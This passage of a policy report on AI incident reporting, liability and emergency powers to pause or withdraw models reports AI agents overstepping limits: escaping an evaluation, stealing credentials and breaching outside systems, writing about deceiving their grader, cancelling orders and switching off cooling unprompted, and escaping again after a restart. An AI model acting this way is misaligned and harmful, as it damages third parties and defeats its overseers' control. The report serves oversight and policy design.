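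Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315, that takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition as California, and that no case of an AI agent breaking out has clearly met it.

The White House demand came from the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump set up in September. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and other unintended actions, the task force told all AI companies to report and correct incidents. It called this a national security obligation, but its statement did not specify penalties or a means of enforcement, according to Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026). Fischer and Presta say that no federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts.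 A developer that stayed silent would therefore displease powerful officials without clearly breaking the law.

The rules with the broadest coverage therefore have the least legal force. The state laws carry fines, but they don't cover most of the incidents in 2026. They also apply only to developers of the largest models, so the freight company whose agent cancelled other firms' bookings would not have to report under any of them. Matias and Zhang note that people had deployed or downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments.

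### Testing the rules on the Hugging Face case

California officials had good grounds to say the attack fell below their threshold. Nobody died or was injured, and SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Of the law's reporting triggers, the one for deception comes closest. The agents wrote about deceiving the software that graded them, and the test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception. But the deception would also have had to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is much harder to establish.

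Even if the attack had qualified, the 15-day limit would have helped little. OpenAI matched its evidence with Hugging Face's on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI told the public. New York's 72-hour limit would have required a report by 23 July.

The EU's position is less clear. Fischer and Presta point out that the attack arguably falls outside the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, since it caused none of the listed harms. The European Commission has said serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. Under the code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, a report on a serious breach would have been due by 25 July. OpenAI notified the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

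All these deadlines start when the developer discovers its involvement. By 20 July, a week had passed since Hugging Face locked the agents out, so no such deadline could have protected Hugging Face. A duty to report internal incidents might have helped, because OpenAI opened a security incident at 19:50 on 5 July, after its agents had taken control of an internal service. If OpenAI had been required to report this within 24 hours, officials would have known more than four days before the breach at Hugging Face.

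Officials might have filed the report away and done nothing, because OpenAI appeared to have fixed the fault. But once Hugging Face had told law enforcement about the attack, an official with both reports would have had good reason to call OpenAI first.

Starting the clock at discovery also favours companies that don't look very hard for incidents. The two months before Anthropic found the false police tip would not have counted towards the deadline. The law could instead start the clock when a company has facts that would give a reasonable person cause to suspect an incident. Companies would then have to record who knew what and when. RadarFirst, which sells incident-management software, already recommends this.

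### Rules with deadlines in hours

Banks and government agencies already report some incidents much faster.

| Rule | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| EU digital resilience rules (DORA), for major IT incidents at financial firms | 4 hours after the firm classifies the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after it becomes aware of it | An interim report within 72 hours of the first, and a final one within a month of the latest interim report |
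| US bank rule, for serious computer incidents | 36 hours after the bank determines that one has occurred | None required |
| US critical infrastructure law (CIRCIA), once its rule is final | 72 hours for a substantial cyber incident, 24 hours for a ransom payment | Updates when important new information emerges |
| US federal agencies' reports to CISA | 1 hour after the agency's security team identifies the incident | Updates as information becomes available |

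DORA has the most useful design for AI. Its four-hour deadline starts when a firm classifies an incident as major. Because a firm might delay that classification, DORA also sets a 24-hour limit that starts when the firm first becomes aware of the incident. The American bank rule lacks this protection, because its 36 hours start only once the bank decides that the incident is reportable. But the American rule prescribes no form, so a bank can comply with a phone call or an email. An AI rule could combine DORA's 24-hour limit with the kind of short message the American rule allows.

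DORA also lets some firms, but not banks, wait until noon on the next working day if a deadline falls on a weekend. AI developers should not have this option, because the agents reached Hugging Face's live systems on a Saturday.

CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* cover incidents in federal agencies' own systems and in those that contractors run for them. Agencies can meet the one-hour reporting limit because they can send their best estimate and correct it later.

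CIRCIA shows how long it can take to make reporting compulsory. Congress passed the law in 2022. In July 2026, SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) described a missed legal deadline and further delays from a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the law's reporting rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November.

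CISA has removed duplicate questions from its cyber incident form and made it easier for analysts to decide which reports to read first (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*). The form also now has more detail from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods (Mascellino). If two victims choose the same entry, software can match their reports even if they would have described the attack in different words. A form for AI incidents would need its own entries for actions an AI takes without being told to, such as "used another agent's credentials".

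### The federal practices on reporting

The voluntary federal guidance lists coordinating with affected parties as practice 8, notifying government as practice 9, and sharing information publicly as practice 10.

Coordinating with affected parties can reduce harm, because victims can cancel stolen passwords, which authorities usually can't do. It also helps the developer, as OpenAI found when Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced some of the credentials in the agents' files. In a fast-moving incident, one person can call the victim while another notifies the government, so the number 8 should not be taken to mean that victims always come first.

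Hoefer says that the guidance creates channels for reporting both incidents and near-misses to NIST, NSA and CISA. This covers much more than the state laws do, because a control incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer. But the agencies say that some practices may apply only to incidents above a certain severity. Until they publish a severity scale, each developer will have to judge for itself whether an incident is serious enough to report.

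Public disclosure can reach victims and witnesses whom nobody has identified yet. Hugging Face's public notice prompted OpenAI to contact the company, and OpenAI's disclosure led other developers to search their own records. But publishing too early could show attackers a flaw that others have not fixed. The developer can usually avoid this by describing the effects immediately and withholding the method until the affected companies have fixed the flaw.

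The task force is designing a separate process that also covers hacks, as well as jailbreaks, where users trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Emil Michael, a defence under secretary and a vice chair of the task force, is in charge of the process. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, but its leaders had already warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

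Developers in December 2026 therefore faced a demand to report immediately, and at least three agencies might have wanted the report. Michael's process would be most useful if it gave developers one address and one phone number, and left the agencies to forward reports to each other.

### Proposals for a wider duty

Two of the seven recommendations in GovAI's September brief would have brought OpenAI's early warnings within the scope of the law. One would extend mandatory reporting to near-misses, and the other to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

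Two more of GovAI's recommendations would make it easier to establish what happened. Developers would have to preserve specified data, and governments would require more reliable ways to trace an action to an agent. GovAI also calls for independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses, which the EU does not require. Developers would have to plan how to fix the failures, the fixes would be checked, and the lessons would be shared with the rest of the industry. The remaining recommendation is to encourage early, candid reports by piloting safe harbours, which limit the legal use of a report against the company that made it.

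None of the seven is a shorter deadline. That makes sense for July, when the main problem was that nobody had to report the early warnings at all. But while an agent is still causing harm, an incomplete report within the hour would be much more useful than a complete one after two weeks.

*AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) combines a broad definition of an incident with a duty to notify government within 24 hours of discovering one. Before releasing a powerful model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not endanger national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident.

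This rule would be demanding if it also applied to models under test. If OpenAI's case had claimed that agents in tests could not use the internet without permission, the company would have had to report what its staff observed in late May, about six weeks before the breach. But the developer writes the claims, so it could reduce its duty to report by making them vague. The agency would need to reject a case whose claims nobody could prove wrong.

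The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require large developers to report serious safety incidents, manage risks under a written framework and undergo independent audits. RadarFirst expects Congress to keep debating the bill's thresholds, deadlines and effect on state laws. The bill had not filled the gap in federal law by 30 November, when Fischer and Presta published their article.

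A wider duty would produce more reports, though probably not an unmanageable number. If ten developers each had two reportable internal incidents a month, officials would receive 240 reports a year. Including near-misses could easily raise that to 2,400. In *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, Healey (2026) sensibly suggests limiting the burden by tying each reporting requirement to a public purpose. An agent that is still uncontained calls for an immediate report because officials may be able to stop it. If a developer's controls blocked an attempt and nothing else happened, the main purpose is learning, and a monthly summary would be enough.

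### A first notice within an hour

The first notice only has to help an official decide whom to call, so it can be short. The example below uses the company whose agent switched off the cooling in 40 cold stores. The guard raised the alarm at 05:00, and at 06:00 the engineers still suspected a power fault.

| Field | What the company could write at 06:00 |
|---|---|
| 1. Sender | Duty manager's name, and a number that someone will answer all night |
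| 2. Report number and time | Report 1, sent at 06:00 UTC |
| 3. What people have observed | Cooling is off in stores that hold vaccines |
| 4. Start and first alarm | Start unknown, first alarm at 05:00 |
| 5. Possible role of AI | An agent controls the cooling. A power fault is also possible |
| 6. System involved | The agent's name, its developer, and the model's version code |
| 7. Whether it is continuing | Yes. 12 stores warm out of 12 checked by 05:40, 28 not yet checked |
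| 8. Who is in danger, and time left | Vaccines spoil eight hours after cooling stops, so at 13:00 at the latest and possibly much sooner |
| 9. Steps taken and evidence kept | Staff are visiting every store. The agent's log has been copied |
| 10. Help needed and next report | Night numbers for the vaccines' owners. Next report at 07:00 |

Someone could fill in this notice within ten minutes if the company had already entered the sender, system and contact details. It has no field for the cause or the legal category, because arguments about either could take hours. The sender can write "unknown" in any field except the first two.

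Even this much would have helped the cold-store company, which did not finish telling the owners until 09:00. An authority that had the owners' night-time phone numbers could have started calling them at 06:00, four hours before the vaccines spoiled. The owners could have gone to check their stores even if nobody could yet tell them why the cooling had stopped.

The company should then send updates every hour while harm is growing or nobody knows how much time is left. Within 24 hours, it should confirm the model version, the number of people or organisations affected, and whether every copy of the agent has stopped. Within 72 hours, it should explain the likely cause and how it has checked that the agent can't resume. A full report could follow after 30 days. If the alarm is false, one line is enough to withdraw the notice, and officials should not hold the false alarm against the sender.

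Staff also need to know when to send the first notice. OpenAI's new rule on pausing after a serious alert could serve as the trigger. If staff have to pause an activity and the agent may have reached an outside system, they could send a notice within an hour of the alert. On 19 July, they would have sent it by 13:03, a day before OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the stolen credentials.

A one-hour duty to notify could bring officials many false alarms. If ten developers each sent one notice a day and an official spent half an hour on each, the work would take five hours a day, which is manageable. But if every business using an AI agent did the same, officials would struggle to find the useful notices. The duty should therefore apply first to large developers and operators of essential services.

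### Candour and liability

A company's lawyers may want to delay even a ten-field notice. Hoefer explains that a candid report could set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. These details would help other developers prevent the same failure, but they would also help a prosecutor or someone suing the company.

In October 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that the White House had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. But a month later the task force recommended that federal agencies limit regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage companies to report critical incidents voluntarily. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news post from the software company Emergent, says officials thought existing standards for regulatory action might be outdated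 and discourage companies from sharing information.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) makes this promise harder to believe. In October, CBS News reported that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, and that it reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents. According to Axios, the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of the task force's four leaders. A developer could reasonably wonder whether a report to the task force would end up in the FTC's files.

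The task force's recommendation would not settle this, because agencies still have to adopt it and it does not bind state attorneys general or private litigants. Twelve months is also short compared with the time an investigation can take. A company that reported near the end of that period would want to know whether a regulator could use the report after the period ended.

An invented example shows why protection might matter. A developer discovers a near-miss that nobody outside the company knows about. Reporting it would cost $2 million in legal fees, investigations and lost business. If the developer keeps quiet, there is a 5% chance the story gets out, and the resulting lawsuits and lost business would cost $20 million. The expected cost of silence is $1 million, so a developer that cared only about money would not report.

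Governments could change this by reducing the cost of reporting to below $1 million, as a safe harbour tries to do. They could also raise the cost of being caught above $40 million, or the chance of being caught above 10%. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would add only $50,000 to the expected cost of silence, even if the law covered near-misses. Under the AI Act, fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could therefore be fined $600 million, which would add $30 million to the expected cost of silence.

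Employees who report dangers can make it riskier for a developer to stay silent about an incident. SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against staff responsible for assessing safety risks who report a serious danger, and it requires large developers to give those staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services.

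The case against safe harbours is fairly strong. Liability gives developers a reason to prevent incidents, and they may take less care if an early report protects them from it. Victims could lose evidence they need to claim compensation. A developer might also rush to report everything it could be punished for, to gain protection for conduct that regulators would have discovered anyway.

It is also unclear how much fear of liability has delayed reports. Fischer and Presta note that the main US law against hacking requires proof that somebody intentionally gained unauthorised access, which is hard to show when an agent acted without instructions. They conclude that companies mostly bear no responsibility for such attacks. In the cases from summer 2026, detection and recognition also took much longer than notification, and a safe harbour can only encourage a company to report an incident it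 has already noticed.

Narrow protection for companies that report seems better than broad immunity. Under CIRCIA, which already offers such protection for cyber incidents, regulators may not base enforcement on information they obtained solely through a company's report, and nobody can use the report itself as evidence in court. Investigators can still demand the logs and other facts in the usual way. The same protection could cover the first notice and the updates on an AI incident. A company should lose the protection if the notice is knowingly false or late, or if the company destroys evidence, and the protection should never excuse a failure to warn victims.

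This would leave lawyers to argue about whether a regulator learned something solely from the report, but they would do so months later, when the argument could no longer delay the response. Each report should also stay protected permanently, even if the scheme is a 12-month pilot. Officials could compare how quickly companies notified them before and during the pilot, and let the scheme lapse if companies had not become faster.

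### Telling other countries

An agent can harm people in a country where its developer has no office and knows no officials. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Fischer and Presta, the company waited a month before telling the Australian government, by email to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

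The delay and the inbox need different remedies. A first notice that accepted "unknown" as an answer would have let OpenAI write to Australia on the day it discovered the breach. OpenAI would also have needed an Australian duty officer's number to reach the right person. Developers can't easily maintain a list of these numbers for every country, but governments could keep one for each other.

DORA has a workable method for cross-border reporting. A financial firm reports to its own national authority, which passes the report to European bodies, and they alert other countries that may be affected. A developer could likewise notify its home authority and the victim, and the home authority could inform the victim's government. But the home authority might delay or withhold the report for political reasons or because it contains secrets, so the developer should also remain free to contact the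 victim's government itself.

Voluntary disclosure has been slow elsewhere too. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside lab, and Fischer and Presta report that Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

In November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web, the declaration sets no deadlines, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Because the US government did not sign, an alert about an American model may have to come from its developer. The signatories could begin by exchanging duty officers' phone numbers and sending one another a test notice, even before they agree on what counts as serious.

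## Deciding who may stop a system, and on what evidence

An official who receives the first notice of an incident can start warning people immediately, but may have no power to stop the AI agent. Somebody needs decision authority, the recognised power to order a step such as pausing a model or cutting off its access. American officials had this kind of authority over banks in March 2023, when they closed two and guaranteed all their deposits within one weekend.

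### Who decided in March 2023

SVB and Signature both held state licences, so state regulators could close them. California's regulator closed SVB on Friday 10 March, citing insolvency and a shortage of cash, and named the FDIC as receiver to take control of the failed bank and settle its affairs. New York's regulator closed Signature on Sunday 12 March and also named the FDIC as receiver.

The FDIC could pay insured depositors on its own authority. But most of the money was uninsured, and a 1991 law generally requires the FDIC to deal with a failed bank in whichever way costs its insurance fund least. To protect all depositors, officials had to use the law's "systemic risk exception". Under the procedure described in GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), at least two-thirds of the FDIC's board and of the Federal Reserve's board had to recommend the exception in writing. The Treasury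 secretary then had to consult the President and determine that the cheapest option would seriously harm the economy or financial stability, and that the exception would avoid or reduce the harm. Both boards voted unanimously to recommend it.

After the decision, the Treasury must document its reasons and notify Congress within three days, the GAO must review the case, and other banks must repay any loss through a special levy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026). The failed bank's regulator must now also report to Congress on how it supervised the bank.

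The process took about two days. In the GAO's timeline, staff began work on the exception on Saturday and the agencies announced their decision on Sunday evening. On Monday, the two bridge banks the FDIC had created to replace the failed ones opened for normal business.

Officials had incomplete evidence. Staff asked other banks for current withdrawal figures and learned that some were suffering runs too. But the Treasury also relied on public returns dated 31 December, ten weeks earlier. It could do so because the law required a judgement about serious harm, not proof that other banks would fail.

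Existing law also set out who could close a bank, who would run it on Monday and who could authorise the cost. The one new measure that weekend, an emergency lending programme for other banks, used a power the Federal Reserve already had.

A quick decision can still be wrong. The FDIC expects the guarantee to cost $16.7 billion. The GAO thinks the FDIC's actions probably helped prevent further instability, but it cannot separate their effect from that of the lending programme. The Congressional Research Service points out that the failure of two mid-sized banks posed little risk on its own, and that officials with broad powers may have "itchy trigger fingers".

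### Who can stop an AI system today

Five steps are available in most AI incidents, listed here from the narrowest to the broadest.

| Step | Who can take it fastest | Likely time | What else may stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke credentials | Whoever issued them | Minutes | Other software using the same credentials |
| Pause a task | Operator | Minutes | One customer's work |
| Halt an evaluation | Developer | Minutes with a prepared tool, hours without | Research |
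| Withdraw a model | Developer or cloud host | Hours | Every service that relies on it |
| Cut computing or network access | Cloud host or network company | Minutes to hours | Unrelated systems on the same machines |

Companies can usually take these steps on their own systems without asking anyone, but governments have fewer options. Police and courts everywhere have general powers, such as seizing machines, but the powers below come closest to an order to stop an AI system.

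| Place | Power | Step it covers | Speed | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The Commerce Department can require an export licence by letter | Withdrawing a model, in effect | Hours | Courts, afterwards |
| European Union | Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | Withdrawing a model | No fixed deadline, and talks may come first | EU courts |
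| United Kingdom | No specific AI power. As a last resort, ministers could make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Potentially any | As long as it takes to draft them | They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves |
| China | Regulators can suspend a public generative AI service for serious breaches, and the State Council can approve temporary network restrictions in an area | Withdrawing a model or cutting network access | No fixed deadline | Administrative appeal, for a suspension |

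China has gone furthest in treating AI as a possible emergency. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Separate guidelines sort generative AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. But the researchers consider China's measures for reducing catastrophic risk during development underdeveloped.

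Most of these powers are for withdrawing a product, whereas the OpenAI incident in July called for halting an internal evaluation. The AI Act largely exempts testing before a model reaches the market, and China's rules on generative AI do not cover systems that the public cannot use, so probably neither would have let an official stop ExploitGym. An authority mostly has to rely on the company's cooperation for the three narrowest steps, which do the least collateral damage.

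### The American order of June 2026

The US government first restricted access to an AI model in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and had given a small number of trusted organisations Mythos 5, a version without strict safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew the models from everyone within hours.

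Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a licence to export something. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

It is unclear whether the law covers AI models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a prompt and gets a reply never receives the model's weights or code, and that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. One provision cited in the letter concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, such as Russia and China, but the order covered foreign nationals from all countries. A lawsuit challenging the order followed on 23 June.

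The two sides also disagreed about the danger. The government said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method revealed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

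Commerce first let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, Fortune (2026) reported on 27 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Fable 5 was back by 1 July. SVB's customers regained access to their bank after a weekend, but the first Mythos users waited two weeks because nobody had prepared the equivalent of a bridge bank. An older model version that customers had already tested could fill that role. The disruption was probably limited because Fable had been public for only three days. Withdrawing a model that hospitals had used for a year would be far more dangerous.

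The June order shows that officials can get a model withdrawn within hours on a shaky legal basis. But an export letter would have been of little use against the attack on Hugging Face, because the main model was an internal prototype and officials did not know whose it was.

Governments can also ask a company to restrict a system rather than order it to. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A request can be as quick as an order, but it gives the company no formal decision to appeal.

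### OpenAI's rule for its own staff

The most important change under OpenAI's new 30-minute pause rule is that staff have to make the case for continuing a test. On 27 June, the test kept running unless somebody made a case for stopping it.

The rule does not specify who decides. OpenAI describes paging its safety, security and research teams, but does not say whose view prevails if they disagree. In its August report, OpenAI promises to clarify "decision rights" for pausing or ending an activity, isolating systems, containing the problem, coordinating notices to affected parties and approving a restart. It is also developing a tool to find and halt evaluations across the company by type. Such a tool might have shortened the five and a half hours it took to begin stopping ExploitGym.

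The night-time contacts in an authority's register should be the people who have the right to stop the system. If a developer cannot name them within a day, officials learn before an incident that the developer may not have decided who they are.

### The leaked Anthropic bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove this to a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

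*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model. It would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

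Calvin's objection is good, though a judge would consider the harm to some extent when deciding whether there was an imminent catastrophic risk. Evidence is a bigger problem in a fast-moving incident. On 16 July, Commerce could not have named the developer in its petition, let alone shown that the agents were about to do $1 billion of damage. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours in other emergencies, so a court could act quickly, but it would need a lower standard of proof for a short pause than for a long ban.

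The June order helps explain why a developer might want a court involved. Rozenshtein notes that days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The draft offers strong protection against both but leaves officials little room to act on early evidence. After the criticism, Anthropic said its wording on overriding state law was "not precise enough" and would change.

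Other members of Congress want to go further. A House bill introduced in July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was trying to add language on containment to the FRONTIER Act, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

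### When a pause is worth its cost

Suppose a developer needs four hours to check whether an alarm is real. Pausing the model costs $2 million an hour in lost work, and a real incident would cost $50 million an hour. A pause therefore costs $8 million, and prevents $200 million of harm if the incident is real. It pays if

probability × $200 million > $8 million

which means any probability above 4%. The length of the check makes no difference here, because both costs grow at the same rate. An official who waited until an incident seemed more likely than not would be waiting far too long.

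Changing the assumptions can move the threshold a long way.

| Situation | Cost of a four-hour pause | Harm prevented if the incident is real | Pause above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | $8 million | $200 million | 4% |
| A real incident also has a one-in-five chance of an irreversible $1 billion loss during the check | $8 million | $400 million | 2% |
| Each pause costs a further $4 million in restarting | $12 million | $200 million | 6% |
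| Hospitals cope for two hours, after which disruption costs an extra $20 million an hour | $48 million | $200 million | 24% |
| The same, but hospitals stay connected and account for 5% of the harm | About $8 million | $190 million | About 4% |

The last two rows show why officials need to know how long each critical customer can manage without a model. If officials can keep the hospitals connected, they can pause the model for everyone else at almost the original threshold. Otherwise, they could pause it for two hours and then decide again, before the hospitals run out of alternatives. Banks that use a model to process payments would need the same treatment.

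When most alarms are false, it makes sense to check briefly before pausing a system. In the earlier example of a monitor with a second check, only one in 235 alarms was real, or about 0.4%. Pausing for four hours after every alarm would cost $8 million each time and prevent less than $1 million of harm on average. If staff first spend half an hour on each alarm and can explain 95% of the false ones, about 8% of the remaining alarms will be real, which is enough to justify a pause. Leaving the system running during that half hour adds about $0.1 million in expected harm, whereas pausing it would cost $1 million.

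OpenAI's 30-minute rule fits this pattern, except where irreversible harm could come within minutes and software has to act first. Frequent needless pauses may also lead staff to ignore the rule or look for ways around it, a drawback the table leaves out.

Nobody will know the probability exactly, but small errors near the threshold have little effect on the expected loss. If the true probability is 5%, an official who wrongly estimates 3% and does nothing loses only $2 million on average compared with pausing. At 50%, doing nothing costs an average of $92 million more than pausing. The estimate of hourly harm deserves more attention, because a tenfold error would move the basic threshold to 0.4% or 40%. Deaths and injuries are hard to put in dollars, so officials should probably consider them separately.

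The calculation counts everyone's losses, but a developer may count only its own. If it would bear only a tenth of the harm from an incident but all the losses from a pause, its threshold for pausing would be 40%. This is the best argument for letting somebody outside the company order a pause. Officials have distorted incentives too. They may order a pause too readily if the public would blame them for an incident but not for the lost work, or too slowly if they fear a lawsuit from the developer.

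### Thresholds agreed in advance

Setting a threshold beforehand saves time and stops people from asking for one more piece of evidence. The Federal Reserve found that Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors kept gathering evidence partly because a shift in policy had increased the burden of proof on them. A threshold also makes favouritism easier to spot, because anyone can check whether officials applied the same threshold to different companies.

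A badly chosen threshold can be reached too late. Since 1991, American bank regulators have had to take specified actions when a bank's capital falls below certain levels. The GAO warned in 2011 that capital is a lagging indicator, so these triggers might expose a problem only when the bank could no longer recover. It recommended that regulators consider adding triggers based on unsafe practices. Regulators raised the capital levels but did not add the other triggers, and two banks that failed in 2023 got into trouble in ways the capital triggers were not designed to catch.

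AI developers already use another kind of threshold, based on what a model could do, to help decide whether to release it. In the frontier safety policies that Zhang and colleagues recommend, a developer commits to safety measures that apply once a model reaches a specified dangerous capability. A voluntary Chinese framework has "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. During an incident, officials also need thresholds based on what an agent is doing, such as using another company's credentials.

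The case for discretion is that nobody can foresee every incident. The Congressional Research Service says that Congress gave officials broad powers over failing banks because system-wide crises are unpredictable and move fast. Officials used these powers five times in 2008 and 2009, never for a bank in receivership and sometimes for programmes open to healthy banks. Congress narrowed the powers in 2010. Stretching the law to meet a crisis its drafters had not imagined may have been necessary, but it could not serve as a permanent arrangement.

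### Guarding against abuse

A power to switch off a company's main product within hours can also be used to punish the company. In June, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and the defence secretary used the occasion to celebrate expelling Anthropic from the Pentagon. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

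The order may still have been justified. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* observes that Anthropic itself considered Mythos 5, the version without safeguards, too risky for public release. If users could easily bypass Fable's safeguards, Fable might pose a similar risk. The government had not published its evidence, so outsiders could not tell whether the order was a reasonable precaution or a vendetta. Written reasons and a second agency's agreement would have made that easier to judge.

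Requiring more signatures slows the decision. The former CISA head who proposed, in the Oman Observer, a weekly AI risks council wants a single senior White House official to be accountable for what happens next. One person can decide faster than two boards but is easier to pressure. The number of people who must agree to a step could instead depend on how much damage it would do. The figures below are rough proposals.

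| Step | Evidence that should be enough | Who may order it | Limit and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke credentials | One use that nobody can explain | The issuer's duty engineer | Review the next day |
| Pause a task or evaluation | A serious alert that staff cannot explain within 30 minutes | The company's on-call staff, or the authority's duty officer if they do not act | 24 hours |
| Withdraw one model version | Two independent records that point to it, and serious harm under way or likely within hours | A senior official, after checking which critical customers would lose service | 72 hours, unless a court extends it |
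| Cut computing or network access | The same, and narrower steps have failed or would take too long | A minister, with a second agency's written agreement | 24 hours, unless a court extends it, with a report to the legislature within three days |

Under this arrangement, fixed thresholds govern the narrow steps, which are easy to reverse, and people have more discretion over the broad ones. The time limits matter as much as the thresholds, because once an order expires, the government must produce better evidence or let the system run. An official should be able to go straight to a broad step if harm is minutes away, but would have to explain the decision afterwards.

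Restarting a system also needs a rule, because OpenAI's agents got out again within about a day of the restart in July. Someone unsure whether to pause a system can pause it and then check, but a mistaken restart gives the agents another chance to escape. Approving a restart should therefore require stronger evidence than ordering a pause, and the person who approves it should not belong to the team whose work is on hold.

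## Rehearsing the first day and judging whether the arrangements work

Rules about who may pause or restart a system only help if people can follow them at night, with some facts missing and others wrong. The cheapest way to test this is a tabletop exercise, in which people respond to an invented incident while an organiser gives them updates.

### An invented incident, hour by hour

In this invented example, a developer sells an agent that orders supplies for 900 organisations, including hospitals. At 20:00 on a Friday, the developer moves 300 of them to a new model version. At each of the 300, the agent starts mistaking about one order an hour for a duplicate and cancelling it, though nobody has told it to cancel anything. The agent runs on a large cloud host for 260 of these customers and on a small one for the other 40. The organiser knows all this, but the players don't. Hour 0 is the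 first alarm, at 22:00.

| Hour | What responders know | What they wrongly believe | What they send | What they decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (22:00 Friday) | A hospital's order for dialysis fluid has disappeared | A member of staff cancelled it | The hospital rings the developer's night line | The developer's engineer restores the order and copies the log |
| 1 (23:00) | The agent has cancelled the order again. A water company and a grocer report the same problem, and all three use one connector to their ordering systems | A thief has stolen the connector's password | The developer sends the authority a first notice. The authority rings both hosts, and the small one doesn't answer | The developer revokes the password |
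| 3 (01:00 Saturday) | Cancellations in the developer's records have fallen from 260 an hour to 60, but a clinic that never used the connector is losing orders. It has the new version, like the other three | The small host doesn't have the new version yet, because the release plan says Monday | The developer tells the authority which version is at fault, and the authority warns hospitals | The developer puts customers at the large host back on the old version |
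| 6 (04:00) | Cancellations at the large host have stopped | The incident is over | The developer reports "all copies stopped", and the authority forwards this to hospitals | The authority asks for updates every six hours instead of every hour |
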